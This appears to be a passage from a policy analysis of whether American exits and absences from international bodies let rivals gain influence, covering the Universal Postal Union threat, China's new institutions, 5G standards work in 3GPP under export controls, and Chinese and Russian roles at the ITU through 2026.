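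Exits by economically powerful states were associated with a lower risk that an organisation would die. The coefficient is so extreme (about −37) that it almost certainly arises because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. It is therefore a poor guide to the size of any benefit. The counts are more useful. Powerful states left 51 organisations, five of which eventually died. The United States left 12 between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and later rejoined six.

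The researchers suggest that a powerful country's exit can push an organisation to reform or unite its remaining members. They also found that organisations were less likely to cease to exist when the country that left later returned. This is partly because a country can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

Losing the largest producer can be fatal to a body, as one of the five deaths shows. Australia mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money and members, and soon dissolved. No rival took it over, because it had little value without Australia.

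### The Universal Postal Union, 2018–2019

In the best-known recent case of a successful threat, the rules moved toward the country that was threatening to leave, and away from China.

The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874 and now a UN agency, sets the terms on which national postal services deliver one another's mail. When China's post office sends a small packet to Ohio, it pays the US Postal Service to deliver it there. These payments, called terminal dues, followed a common scale that charged developing countries less, and China still benefited from the lower rates. Once online shopping took off, a Chinese seller could often send a light packet to an American customer for less than an American seller paid to send the same packet within the United States. American retailers and the Postal Service had complained for years. In 2016 the members agreed to raise China's rates in steps,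 but the Trump administration thought the increases were too small and too slow.

In October 2018 the United States gave the one year's notice required by treaty to leave the Universal Postal Union. It said it would set its own postal rates for incoming packets, but would cancel the notice if the Union agreed to let it do so as a member.

The members met in Geneva in September 2019 for an extraordinary congress, with about three weeks of the notice period left. They voted down a proposal to let every country set its own rates at once, then unanimously agreed on a compromise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year, which easily included the United States, could set their own rates from July 2020, up to a ceiling linked to their domestic prices. Other countries could begin in 2021, with increases spread over several years. Washington withdrew its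 notice in October 2019. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the United States successfully used withdrawal to negotiate lower costs, particularly in relation to China.

The threat worked partly because the United States could get most of what it wanted alone. Foreign packets have to pass through the American postal system to reach American homes, so outside the Union the United States could have charged what it liked to deliver them. Other countries would have had to negotiate separate terms for mail to one of the world's largest markets, probably with delays just before Christmas. As in Slapin's model, leaving would therefore have hurt them a lot. It would also have hurt the United States, which would have needed new arrangements for its own mail abroad and so had a reason to accept a compromise.

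The demand was also easy to meet. It concerned a price, on which negotiators can compromise, and other countries that received many cheap packets also wanted higher rates. China's rates were due to rise anyway, so the threat made the change faster and larger but did not cause all of it.

If the United States had left the Union, it would still have had its higher rates, but the rules for everyone else might well have stayed the same. The common rules changed because the United States was still a voting member and had set a deadline for leaving. A government that wanted to rewrite a technical standard this way would need similar leverage over the other members, and few bodies depend on one country's territory as the postal system does.

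### Does China take over, or build its own?

A rival that wants influence can also create new institutions. Stephen and Scherzinger (2026), in *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, identified 93 that China helped to found between 1990 and 2024. They include formal treaty organisations, regular summits and looser forums, and each involves at least three governments on a continuing basis.

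China was only a founding member in 50 of the 93 institutions, shared a leading role in 27, and was the sole leader in 16. Most of the institutions are regional, and Southeast Asian countries are the most frequent partners. Among those in which China took a leading role, only the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender based in Beijing, has close to a worldwide membership. It is also the only treaty-based organisation in the data that gives China special voting power.

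The United States co-founded 22 of the 93 institutions, most recently a North Pacific fisheries commission in 2012. China did not lead the creation of any of the 22. Stephen and Scherzinger see a rival order forming that is still mainly regional, and they regard Beijing's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a continuation of the same effort.

The study leaves out changes to existing institutions, so it can't show whether China prefers building new ones to taking over old ones. It does show when China began leading new institutions. In the 1990s, when the United States was withdrawing from institutions about as often as it did in Trump's first term, China was not the sole leader of any new one. Its leadership came mostly after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. That timing fits China's growing wealth and ambition better than a response to American absences,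 although many of the withdrawals in the 1990s were failures to ratify treaties, which left no vacant seat for China to take.

China also gained a new institution in development finance, although the United States never left the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. China has long complained that it has too few votes in both, while the United States has the largest share. Stephen and Scherzinger count the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank among the institutions China built to get around the two older bodies. American officials opposed the bank, but more than 100 countries joined it anyway. American power in the older bodies was probably part of the reason China gained the new one.

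## 5G standards: American firms held back by export controls, 2019–2022

The United States reduced its participation in 5G standards unintentionally, whereas the governments in the earlier cases chose to leave, stop paying or not ratify. It never quit the body that writes the specifications, and it wanted American companies to lead there. But in May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Until September 2022, American companies were unsure how much they could lawfully discuss in a meeting that Huawei attended. Some stayed away, while Huawei kept going. This is closer than most cases to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who takes part for reasons that have little to do with the work.

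### How 3GPP writes a standard

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, two from Japan and one each from Europe, North America, China, India and South Korea. A company joins through one of them, which may be outside its home region. Huawei has taken part through both the European and the Chinese organisations, and forty American members belonged through the European one in 2021, according to *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Counts by regional organisation therefore do not reliably show how many members come from each country.

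Companies send engineers with written proposals, called contributions, which range from a new feature to a small edit. The engineers debate and revise them in working groups, each covering one part of the system, such as the radio signal or security. The working groups report to three larger groups that approve the specifications. Companies had submitted almost a million contributions on 5G by October 2023. PYMNTS reports that six companies wrote 54 percent of those made since 2016: the American company Qualcomm and five from other countries, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Samsung and ZTE.

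Standards work costs perhaps $300,000 a year for each engineer, but a company whose patented invention ends up in the standard can charge every phone maker for using it. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* puts the market for 5G patent licences at $15 billion.

The groups decide by consensus and rarely vote. ITIF counted five technical votes in the two years to mid-2021, one of them cancelled. A member that misses three meetings of a group in a row loses its vote there, and regains it at the second meeting it attends after that. This penalty is small and short-lived, and an absent company probably loses more by not being there to object to a draft or bargain over its wording.

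Every two years, each group elects a chair and one or more vice-chairs by secret ballot. A candidate needs 71 percent of the votes to win in the first round. If nobody reaches that, the leading candidates go to a second round. A group's officials are supposed to come from different regions and different corporate groups, unless nobody else is available.

A chair decides whether a group has reached consensus or must vote, and words the question for any vote. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) adds that chairs in some standards bodies have delayed or stalled discussions. But a 3GPP chair is supposed to be impartial, and members who suspect bias can have their objection recorded, appeal to a higher committee or vote to dismiss the chair.

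### How engineers become chairs

American officials have worried about how many chairs of standards groups work for Huawei. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) tests whether engineers win these posts because of their own record or because of their employer. It uses attendance lists from 2,720 3GPP meetings between 1999 and early 2019, and records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. For each of 110 new 3GPP appointments, it compares the winner with everyone else who had attended that group's meetings in the previous year.

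Baron and Kanevskaia found that working for a top company made no significant difference to a person's chances of becoming a chair or vice-chair at 3GPP, once they accounted for experience, patents and the company's general involvement in standards. Between 2014 and 2017 the 20 most active companies supplied 52 percent of the people at 3GPP meetings and 82 percent of the chairs and vice-chairs. But the chairs and vice-chairs had also attended an average of 113 3GPP meetings, about twice as many as other participants, and had more than three times as many recent patents. Baron and Kanevskaia also followed engineers whose employer changed, sometimes only because of a merger. Moving to a top company didn't help them become chairs at 3GPP, though it did seem to help at the IETF.

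Recent attendance mattered far more than earlier attendance. By the study's estimates, each extra working-group meeting in the previous year raised an engineer's odds of becoming chair by about 77 percent, while each earlier meeting added less than 5 percent. An engineer who skipped two of the year's meetings would have about a third of the odds of an otherwise identical colleague who attended them. Some of this may be reverse causation, because people who plan to stand for election have a reason to attend. The research centre behind the study receives money from Qualcomm and Intel, which have an interest in 3GPP looking fair.

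If the estimate is roughly right, a company that kept its engineers away for a year would hurt its chances in the next election and could not fully restore them by sending someone new. The study can't show whether this happened to American companies after May 2019, because its data stop just before then.

### Three years of legal doubt

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. This caused problems in standards bodies because engineers there share unpublished technical information. If someone from Huawei was in the room, describing a design might count as exporting it.

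Standards bodies reacted differently at first. RCR Wireless News' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* reported that more than two dozen American standards groups asked the department for an exemption. The groups wrote that some industry consortia had suspended the Chinese company's membership and that others had restricted it to non-technical activities. For a short time in 2019, 3GPP required its chairs to make a statement about American export rules at the start of each meeting, but it dropped the policy after members objected.

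A temporary 90-day licence allowed companies to deal with Huawei only as far as necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised international body. The American National Standards Institute argued that open standards work had never needed a licence. The department took a stricter view in an advisory opinion published on 19 August 2019. According to ITIF's *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America's Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations*, the opinion meant that companies could not carry out various normal standards activities if Huawei was involved.

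Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021), in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, write that many American companies stopped taking part in working groups where Huawei was active. They studied comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly trade associations, sent to a government inquiry. These organisations wanted looser export controls, so they had a reason to stress the harm. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Entity List, later acknowledged that uncertainty about its rules had made companies limit their participation. This acknowledgement went against the bureau's own interest, though it probably rests on similar comments from industry. Neither source gives the number of companies or names the groups they left.

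In June 2020, the department withdrew the August opinion and created an exemption. Companies could now share low-sensitivity technology with Huawei in a standards body if they had needed no licence to share it before the listing. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross promised that the United States would "not cede leadership in global innovation". However, the exemption didn't cover software or the growing number of other Chinese companies on the list. Ten of the 15 organisations called it insufficient. Qualcomm told the inquiry that the rules might force American companies to give up their leadership, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Controls Contributing to Proliferation of Chinese Tech Standards, Industry Says* (2021).

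The problem also affected Nokia, a Finnish company with a large American business. In 2021 it stopped making technical contributions to the O-RAN Alliance, a young industry group writing specifications that would let a mobile operator combine radio equipment from several makers at one site. Light Reading (2022) reports that Nokia appeared worried about three Chinese members that were under American restrictions. Nokia resumed work after the Alliance took steps to become more transparent, and possibly after American officials gave the company some assurance. The American export rules were therefore holding up a technology that American policymakers had been promoting as a future alternative to Huawei.

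In September 2022 the department widened the exemption to all organisations on the Entity List. It also added software and some encryption technology, as CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains. A body no longer had to meet the official definition of a standards organisation, as long as participants intended to publish the standard. This helped the O-RAN Alliance, which still gave its five founding members vetoes and might not have met the old definition.

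The uncertainty was therefore greatest from August 2019 to June 2020, and it was probably greater in young or informal groups than in 3GPP. The effect is harder to study in those groups because 3GPP has the best records.

### Did Chinese companies gain?

Leadership posts provide the most favourable evidence for the vacuum hypothesis. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, gives the share of 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs from Chinese companies and institutes in three years up to 2021. The full list of officials that 3GPP published in November 2025 allows a similar count by company headquarters.

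| Date | Chinese share of chairs and vice-chairs | Chinese posts | American posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17% | – | – |
| 2017 | 19% | – | – |
| October 2021 | 36% | 20 | 12 |
| November 2025 | 34% | 19 | 11 |

The 2025 count leaves out one chair from Motorola Mobility, an American phone maker owned by China's Lenovo. Including it would put the Chinese share back at 36 percent.

The Chinese share barely moved between 2012 and 2017, nearly doubled by 2021, and then stopped growing. The jump overlaps with the restrictions, as the hypothesis predicts, but there are no figures between 2017 and 2021 to show how much of it came before May 2019. CircleID's *China* (2018) suggests that China's position was already strong, quoting a Chinese trade publication's figures of more than 30 Chinese people in key 3GPP posts and 30 percent of contributions. These figures are second-hand and may count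 posts differently from SESEC, but they date from a year before the listing.

There is also little sign that Chinese companies gained posts at the expense of American ones. ITIF found that both gained posts in the 3GPP groups on services and overall architecture in the few years before 2021. If restrictions had made American companies lose many posts, one might expect a partial recovery after 2022, but they held 12 posts in 2021 and 11 in 2025. Chinese companies may have stopped gaining posts because few were left for them to take. By November 2025 a Chinese company held at least one post in 15 of the 18 groups, and the rules discourage a second from the same region.

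Another measure gives a much lower Chinese share. Baron and Kanevskaia found that people living in China made up 19 percent of those attending 3GPP between 2014 and 2017 but only 8 percent of the chairs. People living in Europe made up 34 percent of attendees and 59 percent of the chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia classify people by where they live, while SESEC classifies them by their company's home country, so a European engineer working for Huawei in Germany counts as European in the first set of figures and Chinese in the second. The difference matters because Huawei has recruited far more people with standards experience than any other company. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* cites this recruitment as a reason to expect more Huawei chairs, whatever American companies do.

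Contribution counts give a less dramatic picture. IPlytics data for 2019, cited by ITIF, put Huawei first with 19,473 contributions on 5G, ahead of Ericsson with 15,072. *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (Alleven, 2020) reported in March 2020, ten months after the listing, that Qualcomm was still among the five leading companies in 3GPP. A later and larger count by ABI Research, reported in RCR Wireless News' *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G*, covers the work relevant to phones and other user devices, about 80 percent of the total. Eight Chinese participants in its top 20 account for 35 percent of all contributions and 33 percent of approved ones, compared with 14 and 12 percent for four American companies.

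Approval rates come closer to measuring outcomes, since they show whose text the group accepted. They did shift in Huawei's favour:

| Company | Approved, 2019 count | Approved, later count |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 30% | 35% |
| Ericsson | 34% | 32% |
| Nokia | 33% | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 33% | 30% |

This shift is consistent with the vacuum hypothesis, but it is small, and the two counts cover different sets of documents. Qualcomm lost three points and Ericsson, a Swedish company, lost two, so very little of the decline could be specific to American companies. An approved contribution can also be anything from a major invention to a corrected sentence.

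Patents are no better a guide to national influence. Companies themselves declare which of their patents are essential to a standard, and analysts disagree about how many really are. According to CSIS, Chinese companies held about a third of declared 5G patents by 2022. LexisNexis' *Who is Leading the 5G Patent Race* (2023) ranked Huawei first by number of patented inventions but third on an index meant to measure their quality, where Qualcomm came first. MLex (2026) reports that in a January 2026 update Huawei was still first by number and had risen to second on quality, behind Qualcomm.

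Royalty rates suggest that Qualcomm still had a more valuable position than Huawei. ITIF cites rates of up to $16.25 a phone for Qualcomm, reported in 2017, and $2.50 for Huawei in 2021. These are asking prices, and they partly reflect older inventions. 3GPP settled the central design of 5G in its first complete 5G specification, finished in 2018, so the firms that stayed away in 2019 could lose influence only over later versions.

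### The comparison that is missing

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the Entity List on American influence. A good one would record each company's attendance, approved contributions and election results over four periods, split at May 2019, June 2020 and September 2022. It could then compare American companies with Korean and Japanese ones, both in groups with many listed Chinese participants and in groups with few.

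If absence mattered, American companies should have lost influence mainly in the groups where companies on the US Entity List were active, and regained some of it after 2022. The study would also have to check who gained influence, because if Ericsson and Samsung wrote the text that Qualcomm would otherwise have written, American influence fell without passing to a rival country.

3GPP's attendance lists make much of this analysis possible, but Huawei attended so widely that there may be few unaffected groups to compare. Foreign companies are an imperfect comparison too, because American export rules can reach them, as Nokia's case shows. The pandemic also moved meetings online in early 2020, removing the cost of travel a few months before the exemption, so a rise in American attendance that summer could be due to either the exemption or the move online.

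Until someone does this work, the strongest claims on either side are hard to justify. In May 2020, ITIF wrote in a headline that the restrictions had killed America's voice in standards bodies. Eighteen months later, its own study found that China did not have outsized influence in 3GPP and that the process was generally fair. Both could be true if American companies lost some influence and others, including European ones, kept China from taking all of it. Alternatively, the headline may have been exaggerated. ITIF's figures on 3GPP fit the second explanation better, but they are weak evidence about the smaller consortia, where the legal doubts were worse. In *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023), ITIF argued that the Entity List had contributed to a split over standards for server energy efficiency. That is a different kind of harm, in which a common standard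 breaks up and neither side controls the whole.

### Do Chinese companies vote as a bloc?

Chair posts and contributions would matter more if Chinese companies acted together. The best-known evidence comes from 2016, when 3GPP was choosing a method for correcting errors in 5G signals. Qualcomm led support for a method called LDPC, while Huawei led support for one called polar codes. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, first voted for Qualcomm's proposal and later voted for Huawei's.

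Lenovo faced what Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* calls an "epic backlash" in China for its first vote. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded that Chinese companies should be united and not let outsiders play them off against each other. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can face political pressure over a technical vote, and that its leaders may give in publicly. It is weaker evidence that bloc voting determines standards, because 3GPP adopted both methods, LDPC for user data and polar codes for control signals. ITIF adds that the affair damaged Huawei's reputation. The vote took place three years before the Entity List, with American companies fully present, so it is not evidence of what their absence allows.

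Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, mention two telecoms meetings at which, according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese participants were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. But of the 15 organisations whose comments they read, only three complained of undue Chinese influence, and only one described an incident. Sheehan and Feldgoise concede that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. However, American standards engineers told them much the same in private as the organisations had in their comments.

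Sheehan and Feldgoise argue more broadly that people who warn of a Chinese takeover misunderstand how these bodies work. Consensus makes it hard for one faction to force a standard through, and companies can usually ignore a bad one because most international standards are voluntary. They acknowledge that this second protection is weaker in mobile networks. A phone has to work on every network, so an operator can't walk away from the common 5G standard. A Chinese gain in 3GPP would therefore bind outsiders, unlike a gain in many other standards bodies, which makes the consensus rule more important in 3GPP.

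### China's own strategy

China had reasons to expand its role whatever the United States did. In the 3G era it promoted its own standard, partly to avoid paying foreign companies for their patents, and it later moved toward shaping common international standards. In 2018 its standards agency began a research project called China Standards 2035. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that the project's recommendations leaned toward a larger role for industry within a state-guided system, and that they caused so much infighting among officials that the government never fully adopted them. American commentators nonetheless often describe the project as a plan for domination. The government followed the project with a national strategy in 2021, with an unrealistic target of matching 85 percent of Chinese standards to international ones.

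Money has probably had more effect than these plans. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, and it helps some of them prepare serious drafts. The drafting help probably matters more than the payments, which also produce many weak proposals. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) cites an academic study of 3GPP in which contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed. Engineers from other countries still have to spend days dealing with the weak proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that this workload has driven some American companies out of standards work at the International Telecommunication Union. Chinese participation there grew before the American companies left, which is the reverse of the order the vacuum argument assumes.

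China's rise is also uneven across standards bodies. In the International Organization for Standardization, which covers many industries, China took part in 465 technical committees in 2005 and 668 in 2021. But it ran the secretariats of only 69 in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. This fits the view that China puts its effort where it has strong companies and a clear interest, such as mobile equipment.

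### The first 6G work

TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* reported that by August 2025, 3GPP groups were studying 6G's requirements, network architecture and radio technology. In November, engineers from Deutsche Telekom, Samsung and a China Mobile institute chaired the three groups responsible. Huawei and Qualcomm each had a vice-chair in the architecture group.

One level up, Samsung chaired the larger group for radio networks and Intel chaired the one for services and architecture. American companies had lost two vice-chairs in Intel's group that March, when people from T-Mobile USA and Apple finished their second terms. Engineers from Deutsche Telekom, China Mobile and LG took the three vice-chair posts, according to 3GPP's records. In the group that handles signalling between phones and the core network, the chair passed from Nokia to an American company, Qualcomm, in 2023,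 according to 3GPP's list. Changes like these are routine, and two or three of them prove little about national influence.

The 6G work could serve as a control case because it began after the 2022 exemption had removed most of the legal doubt. Chinese companies already hold about a third of 3GPP's posts and make about a third of its contributions. If their share of approved contributions rises well above that while Qualcomm, Apple and Intel attend freely, American absence cannot explain the rise.

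## The International Telecommunication Union: Chinese and American leadership, 2014–2026

The United States has never left the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), yet the organization's members elected Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, as Secretary-General in 2014 and again in 2018. He ran unopposed both times. By the time he left office, Chinese delegates were submitting more standards proposals than any other country's. This makes the ITU a useful control case, though an imperfect one, because some Western companies reduced their participation while their governments stayed.

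### How the ITU works

The ITU has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's signals don't interfere with another's. The Standardization Sector writes technical standards, called recommendations, for networks and equipment. The Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks and get people online.

The ITU's 194 member governments hold a plenipotentiary conference every four years. According to ITU (2026), the conference sets general policy, adopts the strategic and financial plans, can amend the founding treaties, and elects the management team. The team consists of the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and a director for each sector. The members also elect 48 governments to the Council, which controls the budget between conferences, and 12 people to the Radio Regulations Board,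 which interprets the binding treaty on radio frequencies and settles disputes under it.

The Council and Board seats are divided among five regions, so a country competes for them mainly with others in its region. If the United States gave up its Council seat, another country in the Americas would take it, and China could not. The top five posts are open to candidates from any region.

Recommendations begin in study groups, where governments, companies and universities submit written proposals and a few editors turn them into a draft. A draft needs consensus, and only governments have a vote, as Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, explain. Approval then follows one of two routes:

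- For most technical texts, the study group agrees that the draft is ready and members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the draft becomes a recommendation.
- For texts with consequences for policy or regulation, the ITU consults every member government. At least 70 percent of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide, and no government at the final meeting may oppose the text.

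A single government can therefore stop a politically sensitive recommendation, provided it attends.

ITU recommendations are voluntary until a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules give them some further force, because governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards. But governments may depart from a standard that doesn't suit a legitimate aim, such as national security. An ITU standard would therefore make a ban on equipment built to it harder to defend, but not automatically illegal. Pollock and Taylor (2021) overstate the rules in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies* when they argue that such a ban would be unlawful.

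### Chinese participation during Zhao's tenure

In April 2021, Pollock and Taylor counted 66 chairs and vice-chairs at the ITU. China held 21 of them, the United States five and Britain four. Ten of the 11 study groups that write telecoms standards had a Chinese chair or vice-chair.

Voo and Creemers, writing a month later, also found Chinese members in the management of all but one of the 11 groups, but judged that South Korea and Japan outweighed China in the key ones. The two accounts may differ because Pollock and Taylor counted chairs and vice-chairs together, and a vice-chair usually has less say over a draft than the chair.

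The number of participating organisations is also inconclusive. Voo and Creemers list 86 from the United States and 70 from China, but 45 of the American organisations and 24 of the Chinese ones were associates, which may work in only one study group. Among organisations that could attend every group, China led by 46 to 41. Chinese delegates had also submitted the most written proposals over the previous decade, with South Korea a close second. South Korea is an American ally, so a high count probably reflects the size of a country's telecoms industry and its government's interest in standards more than any plan to remake the internet.

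Pollock and Taylor argue that China gained influence because there was room for it, an explanation close to the vacuum hypothesis. After the 2008 financial crisis, Western companies saved money by sending fewer people to standards meetings, while China increased its participation, which a 2018 law on standards encouraged further. Observers of ETSI, a European standards body, told them that Chinese candidates sometimes won chair positions only because nobody else had stood.

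This is plausible, but Pollock and Taylor give no attendance figures from before and after 2008, and much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders. Sheehan and Feldgoise described the reverse order at the ITU, saying that a flood of weak Chinese proposals drove some American companies away. Pollock and Taylor's sources made a similar complaint, that Chinese delegates submitted scores of documents shortly before meetings and proposed rejected projects again until some got through by sheer volume. Both accounts could be true if Western companies cut back first and the extra workload then persuaded more of them to leave.

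In either case, the companies' absence mattered more than anything the American government did about its membership. The United States kept its vote and its Council seat throughout, but it still needed companies to provide engineers willing to spend three years editing a draft.

### New IP

Data crosses the internet in packets, which carry their destination address in a format set by the Internet Protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains that protocol. In 2019 Huawei proposed a new design, called New IP, to the ITU. Huawei argued that emerging technologies would need features that today's internet could not provide, such as guaranteed delivery times.

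The idea became famous in March 2020, when the Financial Times reported that China wanted to reinvent the internet. The newspaper said that two state-owned Chinese operators and a government-linked research institute were backing Huawei. It reported that their design included a "shut-up command" that would let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from an address. It also said they planned to push the standard through at an ITU conference later that year.

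Voo and Creemers, following the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, say this account contained serious errors. Huawei had asked the ITU to start research on future networks, not to approve a standard. Its technical paper was short on detail and did not solve basic engineering problems, including how the new design would work alongside the old one. Huawei acknowledged the shut-off feature, but said it was a defence against attacks that flood a website with traffic, and that American engineers were developing similar tools.

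Internet engineers objected to New IP, saying that the IETF and others were already working on the problems Huawei described, and that a second set of protocols, written in a body with no record in this field, might not work with the existing ones. Pollock and Taylor feared that New IP would replace shared governance of the internet with state control and make surveillance easier for whoever ran the network. The proposal also alarmed Western governments, and members of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission about it.

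The ITU never adopted New IP as a standard. Huawei and its partners had supposedly planned to win approval at a conference that the pandemic delayed until March 2022, and by then the proposal had lost momentum. Pollock and Taylor warned in 2021 that parts of it might return under other names.

It would probably have failed even without American opposition. European governments disliked it, and any of them could have objected. Voo and Creemers thought it highly unlikely that the ITU's members would accept any standard allowing central control of this kind. American opposition may have encouraged others to object, but there is no sign that it was the only obstacle.

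Even with the ITU's approval, thousands of network operators and equipment makers would have had to rebuild their systems to use New IP. Such changes are slow. The IETF accepted IPv6, the latest version of the existing protocol, in draft in 1998 and made it a full standard in 2017, yet in January 2021 only a third of visits to Google's network used it. New IP also lacked the support that IPv6 had from the engineers who run the internet. China could still build a New IP network at home without anyone's permission, and Pollock and Taylor cite reports of a test network linking more than 40 Chinese universities.

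### Facial recognition

Chinese participants did most of the early drafting of the ITU's facial-recognition standards. Study Group 16, the multimedia group, had divided its work into 14 topics. When Voo and Creemers looked at the topic on visual systems, Chinese participants were the editors of all 12 drafts under way, including one on requirements for face recognition in visual surveillance. The Financial Times had reported in 2019 that the companies involved in this field included the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the operator China Telecom.

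With no earlier standard, the editors had a lot of freedom. They might decide, for example, which personal characteristics a system should be able to record, or which technical functions a buyer should ask for. If a city copies the standard into its requirements for a new camera network, companies whose products already have those functions will find it easier to win the contract.

However, Voo and Creemers stress that editing a draft doesn't automatically lead to the adoption of a standard, and other members can change or block a text before approval. The claim about users was also a forecast. The Financial Times cited a concern that developing countries might turn ITU standards into policy, not a finding that they had.

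To show influence, a researcher would have to compare the approved recommendations with the Chinese drafts, find laws or tenders that cite the approved versions, and check whether those citations changed what buyers chose. The last step is difficult because Chinese cameras are popular for other reasons. A city that buys from Dahua because the price is low will end up with Chinese technology whatever the ITU recommends.

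This case fits the vacuum hypothesis better than New IP does, although the United States was a member throughout. No established group of engineers was defending an older standard, and hardly anyone else seems to have wanted to do the drafting. If there was a vacuum, Western companies created it, and a formal American exit would have added little.

### Did the Secretary-General's nationality matter?

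Zhao had held only a minor engineering post at China's telecoms ministry before he joined the ITU in 1986. He had worked there ever since. Voo and Creemers contrast him with the Chinese nationals who led two other international standards organisations in those years, both of whom had held senior positions in large state-owned companies.

Critics of Zhao point mainly to the ITU's involvement in China's Belt and Road programme and to his public defence of Huawei as its conflict with the United States grew. The ITU signed a letter of intent at the programme's first forum in 2017, and reportedly went on to work with a Chinese state bank on communications networks connected with the programme. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, presented these actions as corruption of the agency.

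Voo and Creemers suggest more innocent motives. One of the ITU's main tasks is to bring telecommunications to developing countries, and China has supplied much of their equipment. Defending Huawei also meant defending the process that produced the 5G standard, because Huawei had contributed so much to it.

Both readings are consistent with the evidence, and Zhao's motives may not matter much. An ITU signature made the Belt and Road programme look internationally approved, much as UNIDO's support did. China probably gained some prestige and publicity that it might not have gained under another Secretary-General.

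The evidence that Zhao changed the standards is much weaker. A Secretary-General doesn't approve recommendations, and member governments appoint the study group chairs at a separate assembly. New IP failed while Zhao was in office. Chinese participants edited the surveillance drafts in those years, but they could have volunteered to do so under a Secretary-General from any country. A better test would compare China's share of approved recommendations before 2015, during Zhao's two terms and since 2023, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

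The conduct of Zhao's American successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, also suggests that nationality is a poor guide to how a Secretary-General will act. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which she submitted to the Council, describes the agency's AI work under three headings, one of them "Standards and Policy", and mentions a request for more money to support that work. In the same year, the American government was trying to stop the ITU from doing any work on AI governance. Bogdan-Martin was carrying out a resolution the members had adopted, as any Secretary-General is supposed to do.

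### Russia's defeats since 2022

The members chose Zhao's successor in Bucharest in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bogdan-Martin, then director of the ITU's Development Bureau, beat Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister, by 139 votes to 25. Many commentators described the election as a choice between an open internet and one under state control. The war probably contributed as much to the large majority as that choice did, since the members also voted Russia off the Council.

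Russia tried to return at the next plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha in November 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reports that its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board won 58 votes, while the successful candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan won 111 and 70. Russia also failed to win a seat on the Council, receiving 72 votes according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

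These numbers can't be compared directly with the 25 votes of 2022, because a contest for several regional seats works differently from a two-candidate race for the top job. But Russia came within 12 votes of a Board seat, which suggests its isolation is no longer as deep as the 2022 result implied. One UN diplomat told Reuters that Russia's chances were rising because some governments want to restore trade and security ties with it and hesitate to oppose it openly. Russia also lost elections for the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and the World Health Organization's board in 2025.

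Russia's case differs from an American withdrawal because Russia never wanted to leave. It is still a member, so it can attend meetings, submit proposals, vote and object to a text. But it has lost its say over the budget between conferences and its part in interpreting the radio treaty. Satellite operators and armed forces depend on the Board's rulings, so the second loss could be damaging, but it would affect particular disputes over frequencies rather than the ITU's general policies.

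The Board seats that Russia wanted went to Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, two former Soviet republics, rather than to a rival, because the rules reserve those seats for Eastern Europe and northern Asia. This kind of regional quota limits what any rival can gain when a country loses its seat.

Russia has long wanted to give governments and the ITU more authority over the internet, and that aim also survived Russia's exclusion. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists Doha conference proposals on the security of the domain name system, internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks. A group of African countries also wanted to change how the ITU reviews its telecoms treaty. These governments have their own reasons to raise the subject, such as the cost of internet traffic. An idea that several countries support can stay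 on the agenda even when its best-known supporter has no posts. The same should apply to American positions that Europe and Japan share.

### The elections in Doha

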